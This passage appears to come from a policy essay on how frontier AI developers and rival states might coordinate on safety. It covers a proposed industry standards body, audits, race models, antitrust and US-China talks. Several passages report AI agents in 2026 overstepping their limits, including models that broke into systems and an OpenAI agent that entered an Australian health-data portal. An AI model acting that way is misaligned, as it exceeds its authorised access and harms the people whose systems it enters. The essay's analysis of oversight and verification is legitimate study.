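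The companies initially wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

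The main functions of the proposed body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would be to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, decide how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, as the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does.

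A shared rule for reporting incidents would probably do the most to prevent misreading. In 2026, Anthropic told the public about its models' break-ins within a week of finding them, while Google took about seven weeks. If both had to report within, say, ten days, others could at least infer from silence after the deadline that a company had found nothing or was breaking the rule. A body that only enforced developers' existing promises would leave the differences between those promises in place.

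Meta and many open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, are not expected to be among the first companies assessed. The authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord and called it "a significant positive step". The Accord is based on the view that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so a company can support it while opposing a body that sets rules for the whole industry.

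The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on September 24 that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There is no reliable report that it had opened by early December, although some news aggregators claimed that it had launched in October. In late September, the working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive and had not yet approached some of them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. Her appointment could create a conflict of interest if the authority also decided whether METR was fit to audit its members.

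### Amodei's three steps

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already talking when Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. In it, he proposed three steps, each requiring more cooperation than the last.

The first step is for each frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators. The Los Angeles Times describes these as outside teams with offices, access badges and company laptops, who could see how a developer trains its models and whether it follows its safety rules. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic promised to accept evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

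In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that this could involve checkpoints. For example, a model that can exploit software flaws without human help at a certain success rate might have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could train it further. Developers could also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to build better AI.

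One developer may think a model that can hack will mostly help defenders, while another fears it will be used to attack hospitals. A checkpoint of this kind would settle the disagreement by requiring both to do the same thing when their models reach the same score. An embedded evaluator could not settle it, because both developers already know the facts.

The third step would extend limits to authoritarian countries, including China. Amodei thought an agreement to ban a few obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest to reach, and a limit on the overall rate of AI development would be the hardest.

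### Believing a claim about a hidden model

Suppose developer A announces that its unreleased model has strong safeguards. Developer B cannot test the model, and A would probably say the same if the safeguards were weak, so the announcement should hardly change B's mind. An auditor's report is more informative if a developer with weak safeguards is less likely to receive a favorable one.

How much more confident B should be after a favourable report depends on how often the auditor approves false claims. The table shows how confident B should be if the auditor approves 95 percent of true claims.

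| B's confidence before the report | Auditor approves 80% of false claims | Approves 20% | Approves 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 83% | 95% |
| 20% | 23% | 54% | 83% |

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the stag hunt, a hunter should wait for the stag only if he is more than 75 percent sure his partner will do the same. If B needs the same confidence and starts out 50 percent sure, an auditor that approves 20 percent of false claims is strict enough. If B starts out 20 percent sure, it needs a much stricter auditor. An auditor that approves nearly every claim is of little use to anyone, even if all the claims it approves happen to be true.

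Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose telling outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves by grading it at one of four levels:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole.
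- Level 3 would require the auditor to take still less for granted.
- At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

The proposal recommends level 1 audits for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a rival that suspects a developer of deceiving its auditors cannot yet get an audit that would rule this out. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from mandatory audits, but admitting that the best audits are not yet possible does not obviously serve that interest.

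An auditor also needs reasons to be strict. Companies usually pay for their own audits, and an auditor that gives a client a failing result may lose its business. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. They would also standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and create a body to check the auditors.

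Even an accurate audit soon becomes outdated, because developers keep changing their models. If a company audited once a year weakens its safeguards at a random time, the next audit will be six months away on average. An embedded evaluator might notice within days. The delay may matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can collapse when a firm has long enough to race in secret before its rival finds out.

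The Accord does not require companies to publish their audits, so a rival may not learn what an evaluator finds. An evaluator who can report only to company A's board may make A safer while leaving its rival, B, as suspicious as before. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies make firm, public commitments, independent auditing will remain a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" measure. Even METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol.

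A developer could let its evaluators publish short answers to questions that its rivals had agreed on in advance. The evaluators might report whether any internal model has crossed the threshold for cyberattacks, whether its safeguards meet the standard, and whether the company has started a large training run that it has not declared. Yes-or-no answers would reveal little about how the model works. However, the company must not be able to block unwelcome answers, or rivals will have to wonder whether each missing answer was one it blocked.

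### How much a common limit on speed might achieve

Most of the measures so far check whether developers keep their promises. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates what would happen if a common rule also limited how fast they could develop AI.

The model has three identical labs. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among making its AI more capable, making it safer, and serving customers. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the future profits of all three. If they avoid a catastrophe, a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value.

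Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also delays profits. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when the risk is small.

If a common rule delays all three labs by a month, the only loss is that profits arrive a month later, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 percent. A lab that is free to race would wait a month only if doing so reduced the hazard by about 8.3 percent. Of that figure, 0.25 percentage points come from the wait for profits, 0.5 from the lab considering only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 from the lower chance of winning the prize if it delays.

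| What the labs do | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab almost stops | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Every lab must give 25% to safety but may choose its speed | 75% | About 16 months | 53.6% |
| A common rule limits speed but may add no more than 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
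| A common rule limits speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If the common rule also requires every lab to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1 percent.

In the model, one lab's restraint achieves only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Its rivals do slow down somewhat in this case, but when the prize is smaller they can respond to slight restraint by speeding up. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again even if it were certain that the others would keep their word. The labs do not misread one another, but they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, so a common rule helps by changing what they gain from racing.

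Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it lets each company choose its own speed. If the Accord's audits made companies work harder on safety, the row on safety spending suggests that risk would fall by about 21 percentage points at best, although the labs would offset part of the benefit by racing faster.

The model's inputs are unmeasured assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs give half their computing power to capability research, then sets how much being early improves a lab's chance of the prize to a value that makes the labs do this. The model therefore can't show that real labs are racing this hard. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule still reduces it to 3.8 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no value for the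 advantage of being early makes the labs choose the assumed speed.

The common rule is also far more drastic than "pacing" suggests. At 0.06 percent, a lab with $1 billion worth of computing power would use $600,000 worth for capability research. In November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, while this rule adds more than four years. If the extra delay is limited to one year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

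The result for safety spending is probably too pessimistic. In the model, labs that have to give a quarter of their computing power to safety put the rest into capability research and leave none for customers, because customers bring them no income. Real companies have to pay their bills, so they could not speed up their research as much.

### The risk of breaking antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look very similar. According to Holland & Knight, if an American court regards such an agreement as merely a restriction on output, it is illegal even if its purpose is good. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court weighs its benefits against its harm to competition.

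A company that invites an evaluator into its own offices takes little antitrust risk because it makes no agreement with its rivals. Common testing standards carry more risk, though Gan notes that Justice Department guidance lets courts weigh the benefits of qualifying projects to develop standards. A joint limit on speed, the rule that helps most in Gan's model, carries the most risk and is therefore the hardest to adopt legally without the government.

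Amodei acknowledged this and suggested that the government could act as a mediator or waive antitrust restrictions. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Both may be right, since Altman's claim applies better to evaluators and test standards than to a limit on how fast companies develop AI.

The antitrust worry is practical as well as legal. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor can release its model. For instance, three companies whose models have just passed a difficult test might sincerely believe that everyone should have to pass it, and also benefit if a fourth needs another year to pass. The companies could reduce this danger by letting people with no stake in the outcome set the threshold and by publishing the reasons for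 it. But setting it would still require help from the companies' own engineers, who understand the models best.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies in one country writing them. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which suggests that he objected to who makes the rules.

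A common rule can also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million audit would cost 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10 percent for one with $50 million. SB 53 deals with this by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. But a small company can still train a dangerous model. A threshold based on a model's capability would cover that company, and larger companies could pay part of its audit.

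Open-weight developers cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Mistral, for example, has promised in the Paris call to shut down systems that go wrong. It can switch off its own service, but the copies will keep running on its customers' computers. A rule that relied on shutdowns would therefore have to treat open-weight models differently, perhaps by requiring stricter tests before release.

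Gan's model supports both sides of this dispute. In it, labs race harder when there are more of them, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four. An established company could use this result to argue for keeping others out. But if every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Publishing an AI model's weights months after training reveals much less, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals who would use the findings.

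### Rules that the least careful member will accept

If every developer must agree to a rule, the least careful one can hold out for a weak rule. Suppose five developers would accept at most 2, 6, 8, 12 and 12 weeks of compulsory testing before a release. A unanimous rule can require at most two weeks. If the rule requires eight weeks, three developers will join, and the other two will stay out and can release their models sooner.

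The record so far fits this worry. Six companies, including Meta, back the White House Accord, which does not address speed. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes principles that executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies helped to launch on December 4. Under these principles, developers and users of AI are to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Few companies would openly disagree with that, and it is little help in predicting what they will release.

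Even a rule weak enough for every developer to accept could be better than none. A developer that tests for only one week because it fears falling behind might accept two if its rivals had to do the same. More careful developers could still test for longer. Anthropic already separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and a common rule could bring its practice closer to the latter.

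A minimum standard risks becoming the norm. Once an auditor has certified that two weeks of testing are enough, a company that now tests for twelve may find it harder to justify the other ten to its investors. Developers could guard against this by publishing what they do beyond the minimum, so that rivals and customers would notice if they stopped.

They could also begin with good practice and make it compulsory later. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British AI Security Institute hopes that practices it develops with companies could later inform formal standards, but it does not want to impose requirements. This avoids a weak compromise at the start, although the companies that most need to change can ignore the advice.

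### Making the rules stick

A developer has less reason to break a rule if the expected penalty is greater than the expected gain. If a secret month of forbidden training were worth $2 billion to a company, and its evaluators had a 50 percent chance of discovering it, the penalty would have to be more than $4 billion to outweigh the gain. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the White House Accord sets no penalty. The Standards Authority's founders have not said what powers it would have.

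Better monitoring helps, but even if the evaluators were certain to find the training run, the penalty would still have to exceed $2 billion. A fine that large would probably need a new law, and a voluntary body could do little to a member that resigned rather than pay.

Customers and insurers could provide some of the missing pressure to comply. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence, and insist on insurance against AI risks. A company that failed its audit might then lose contracts worth far more than a fine. This would affect developers that sell to governments and cautious businesses more than those that earn their money elsewhere or whose investors care mainly about building the most powerful AI first.

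## Differences between national regimes

States can do each other far more harm than companies can, so they need to be more confident that a rival will hold back before they do the same. In the assurance game between two developers, A's worst payoff is 0, and A should hold back if it is more than one third sure that B will. For a state, the worst outcome might be losing a war. If that outcome has a payoff of −10 and p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better only if 5p − 10(1 − p) > 3p + 1(1 − p), which requires p to be above about 85 percent.

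States also tend to have worse evidence about rivals' systems, since they cannot buy a rival's military software and test it. Their officials worry about misreading one another. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks with China on AI were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What "safety" means in Beijing and Washington

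The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese rule on AI *anquan* may concern the political content of a chatbot's answers, the theft of passwords or the risk of AI contributing to an epidemic.

In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued AI safety standards that list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Alex Colville of the China Media Project found that one set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Companies must file a model with the agency and meet its standards before they can legally launch it in China.

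The American government mostly discusses AI safety in terms of national security. In June 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but kept it working on the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points, and said the government should buy only models free from "top-down ideological bias". Both governments care about a model's politics, but only China makes acceptable political answers a condition of launching a model to the public.

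DeepSeek's R1-0528 model did well by one of these standards and badly by the other, so a Chinese official could cite test results to call it safe while an American official cited others to call it dangerous. When Colville asked it to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, it named none and praised the Chinese government's work. CAISI reported in September 2025 that, under a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

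People in both countries worry about catastrophic risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge on AI safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it "a surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards. Colville is more doubtful, because ten of the 17 had helped to write the standards on socialist values and probably had those in mind as well. Both could be right, since a company can test its model for help with anthrax as well as for opinions on Taiwan.

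Each side can go wrong by trusting the other's words too much or too little:

| What one side sees | What it may wrongly conclude | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese standard that begins with socialist values | Chinese developers ignore catastrophic risks | China's governance framework covers them, and developers may test without publishing |
| A Chinese pledge on "AI safety" | Chinese developers mean what Western ones mean | The word also covers political content |
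| An American institute that drops "safety" from its name | The United States has stopped testing for dangerous abilities | The institute still runs such tests |
| American limits on chip sales, justified by security | American talk of danger is only an excuse to hold China back | Officials can want the lead and also fear an attack |

A shared glossary would help with the first three rows, but the fourth is harder. After the November summit, Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks (UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*). On this view, staying ahead is a safety measure, and Chinese officials could understand that perfectly and still feel threatened.

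### Weapons tested in secret

Armies have good reasons to hide their test results. If a targeting system fails in fog, an enemy who read the results could choose to attack on a foggy day. But secrecy also hides careful testing, so a rival can't tell whether an army tests its systems thoroughly.

Suppose states A and B are both developing software to steer a swarm of drones, and proper testing takes 18 months. In January, A learns that B has flown a prototype. If B skips most of the tests and fields its drones in July, A could spend a year without an answer to them. A's generals can't rule this out, and they will get more blame for being unprepared than for overestimating B, so they may well plan for July and cut their own tests. If B was going to test for the full 18 months, it will see A's drones in July and conclude that A is reckless.

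State A could try to reassure state B by promising not to field any system that hasn't passed a certain test. This makes A easier to predict, but B also learns how long it has before A can field a new system. If B is hostile, it could use that time to get ahead. The promise is therefore safest for A when A already has a comfortable lead or can check that B is keeping a similar promise.

Published rules don't always make a country's conduct much easier to predict. A Pentagon directive revised in January 2023 required realistic testing of autonomous weapons and extra approval by senior officials for some kinds. It also called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which many people wrongly take to mean that a person must approve every attack. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a paper for talks at the United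 Nations that year, it described such weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started. A weapon that could be stopped wouldn't fit that description, so an American who had heard only that China supported a ban would expect far more restraint than China had offered.

The same problem could arise from the summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government explained how anyone would check this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the agreement could mean a commander must approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. The Chinese account included keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. If China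 later automates individual strikes, Americans may accuse it of breaking a promise it doesn't think it made.

### The missile gap

In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the country, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The true number was about four, less than a hundredth of the highest forecast.

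Khrushchev's boasts were only part of the cause. Analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but had too little evidence of how many the government wanted. The first Soviet missile, the R-7, was enormous and took hours to prepare for launch, so Soviet leaders built very few and waited for better ones. The Americans had misjudged both what the Soviets could build and what they would decide to build. Self-interest probably affected the estimates too, as the US Air Force wanted more missiles of its own and tended to give the highest figures.

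The Americans knew by late 1961 that they were ahead of the Soviet Union, but they still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. By then the programme had supporters in Congress and the Air Force, and there were strategic arguments for it that did not depend on a missile gap.

An analyst today could repeat the mistake by counting China's AI chips and assuming that the government will put them all into one giant training run. Satellite photographs are less likely to correct the error this time. Satellites can photograph data centres as well as missile launchers, but a picture of a data centre won't show what its computers are training or whether the resulting model has any safeguards. A count of launchers also stays roughly right for months, while a developer can copy a finished model in an afternoon.

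### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships often followed each other in the 1960s, and sometimes collided. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Crews pointed guns at each other, and pilots flew low over the other side's decks. A nervous captain could have mistaken any of this for the start of an attack.

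In May 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships shadowing one another to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and it banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The navies agreed on signals for their manoeuvres, promised to give several days' warning of activities that would endanger shipping, and met every year to review complaints.

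The agreement between the American and Soviet navies did not limit the number of ships or require either side to change its strategy. American carriers still patrolled and Soviet ships still followed them. A captain only needed to know what the other ship would do when it came close, so the navies could share a few rules of conduct while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Both considered the agreement a success, and it lasted through the tensions of the early 1980s.

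The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not prevent every collision. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The crews had not misread each other's signals, but their governments disagreed about whether foreign warships had a right to pass through Soviet waters. In 1989 the two governments agreed on a common interpretation of the law of passage.

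AI agents lack some of the features that made the 1972 agreement work. A warship flies a flag, and its crew can see a breach of the rules as it happens. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers might belong to the Chinese army, a Californian company or a teenager, and the hospital may not notice it for weeks. The agreement also relied on captains who would obey it, but some of the AI agents involved in the incidents of 2026 went beyond the limits of their tests. An AI version could still cover what governments do after an incident, such as how quickly they warn each other and what they hand over.

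The United States and China have had a naval arrangement of this kind since 1998. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes a meeting under it in November, in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Relations between the two countries worsened after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The navies then had more to discuss than usual, but UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that the meetings stopped for about 20 months, until April 2024.

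### Confidence-building measures for AI

Confidence-building measures are steps that make a rival's military conduct easier to understand without limiting its forces. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied the idea to AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They worried that states would misunderstand what autonomous systems were doing and would cut testing short for fear of falling behind.

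Under some proposals, states would say publicly that they take testing seriously, explain their procedures, and work on common standards. An army could reveal that all its systems go through four stages of tests and that an independent office signs off on the last, without disclosing that one of them fails in fog. This would reassure a rival somewhat, but an army could describe an excellent procedure and then ignore it.

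Horowitz and Scharre also suggested an agreement on autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. If a drone boat suddenly turns towards a destroyer, the captain has seconds to decide whether it is attacking or has a software fault. Rules about how close such boats may come would make this easier to judge, because the captain could see whether the boat was following them. Other measures include keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas and keeping nuclear launches under strict human control. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

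These measures suit drones and ships better than the models that companies train. A rule about distance makes no sense for a language model, and much of the danger arises before anyone deploys it. The testing proposals are more useful for such models, but the international network of government testing institutes has no Chinese member, so it offers no way to pursue them with China.

### The dialogue and the incident channel of 2026

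The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

The US and Chinese announcements give the two countries' AI dialogue different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump said Xi seemed to like his new term. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. This difference probably does no harm, since everyone knows both names mean the same dialogue, but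 a similar difference over what counts as an "incident" could do a lot of harm.

The announcement of a US-China communication channel for AI incidents did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the governments must first agree on what a "major risk" is, or later coordination will be impossible. It also called for reporting deadlines and consequences for a government that fails to report.

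A communication channel between governments could be useful because an accident and an attack can look the same from outside. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health data. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it is unclear how Washington would have assured Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack if the target had been Chinese (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). A government could make its assurance more convincing by handing over the agent's records and shutting the agent down while the other side watched its own systems recover. A phone call would not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call to deny it.

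The American government would also have to know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. California usually gives companies 15 days to report. In that time, a Chinese victim could find the break-in, trace it to an American company and draw its own conclusions.

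Both governments had promised another exchange in November, but it is uncertain whether the planned session took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, so the two leaders arguably kept the promise themselves. On November 24, however, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as November 27. There is no reliable report that the officials met that day or that either side cancelled the session.

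Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round, and the two countries prepared for the second through their trade talks. This involves senior officials, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt the work on AI. The trade truce was due to expire on January 10, 2027, and the presidents planned to meet again in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

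### Safety work that rivals could share

Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four risks of such joint safety work: it could make AI everywhere more dangerous, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

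Some safety techniques also make models more useful. Training a model on human feedback, for example, improves both its behavior and its value as a product. Testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons raises a secrecy problem, because a good test question may contain information that rival governments want to keep from each other.

Bucknall and colleagues found two areas particularly suitable for cooperation. One is research on verification, meaning ways for each side to check what the other is doing. The other is shared protocols, such as an agreed procedure for testing a model. Such a procedure can require testers to try each task ten times and report every success, and it does not have to include the tasks themselves. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so cooperation in a low-risk area could still achieve little.

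Cold War rivals cooperated on some nuclear safety and verification measures. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, and an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans as well. Later, in the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests.

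Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager suggested in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) that the leader in AI share some of its technology if the laggard stops racing. They modeled this exchange on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get access to civilian nuclear technology.

The simplified race in *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows why both sides might accept a deal in which the leader gives the laggard something in return for waiting. A disaster counts as −1. With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard expects −0.4 from gambling on unready technology and −0.5 from waiting, so it gambles, and the leader then expects −0.25. Both would be better off with a deal that was worth more than 0.1 to the laggard and lowered the leader's payoff by less than 0.25.

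However, the gift may make cheating more attractive. If it raises the laggard's chance of winning a gamble from 30 to 50 percent, gambling is worth −0.3. The laggard will then keep its promise only if it would lose benefits worth more than 0.2 by cheating, twice the previous threshold. A leader should therefore prefer to share things that don't help in a race, like the nuclear locks, or things it can take back.

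Rented computing power might suit such a pact because the leader could cut it off. But in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead. Such a pact seems unlikely for now, though safety procedures would be easier to give than chips.

### Checking a pact between states

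Some transparency that would prove a state is keeping an agreement would also make it easier to attack. Letting a rival's inspectors into a military laboratory may show them what to target, whereas a company that admits an auditor risks its trade secrets. No court above the two states can compel either of them to admit inspectors.

Limits on AI research are especially hard to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new techniques behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these techniques with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. A government could hide a machine of that size in a spare room, and Scher knows of no way to find all such machines. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need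 more chips and be easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, inspectors who work full-time inside AI companies, and software that reads a company's code and reports only violations. Some have precedents, such as the resident inspectors who have worked at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets its members demand inspections at short notice, but none has ever done so, which suggests that a right to inspect can be hard to exercise even when everyone has agreed to it.

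Perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance AI, so inspectors could keep track of many of them. This will become harder if AI systems take over the research, since they are easy to copy and hard to find. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence and so has reason to want verification to work. But he says some of the methods are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

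Even a pact that both sides can verify may not last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause. Neither gets more capable during the pause, but both keep adding chips, so each could progress faster if it cheated. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to catch up by cheating.

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. It needs more than six months because it had been learning most of what it knew from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. After two years of pausing, growth in computing power has cut the catch-up time to 5.7 months. If one country cheats, the other then has less time to discover it and respond, so it has to monitor more closely. The pact stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls to about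 6.9 months, because the necessary monitoring then costs more than a country gains from cooperating.

| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. The lengths in months depend on invented payoffs and growth rates. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out the military danger of letting inspectors in. Including that danger would probably shorten the pact further.

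Pausing alone is riskier. In the same example, some limits on the leader reduce its own chance of causing a catastrophe but increase the overall chance of one, because they slow the leader late in the race and let a less restrained follower catch up when the technology is very powerful. A government that fears a rival will exploit its caution may therefore be judging that rival correctly.

Equal computing power does not make an AI pause easier to keep. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked between two navies that could sink each other's ships, because a captain gained little from any one violation, but a country that secretly breaks an AI pause might gain a permanent lead.

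## What common safety standards did in other industries

The standards authority that AI developers are planning has no track record yet, but chemical companies, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have followed common rules for decades. Researchers have mostly studied whether those rules reduced pollution, accidents or fraud, and have studied much less whether companies became better at predicting each other's conduct.

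### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans hardly distinguished one chemical company from another, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. By 1990, 14 percent viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 percent in 1980.

In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to follow. The codes listed over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the rule on reducing waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach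 a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

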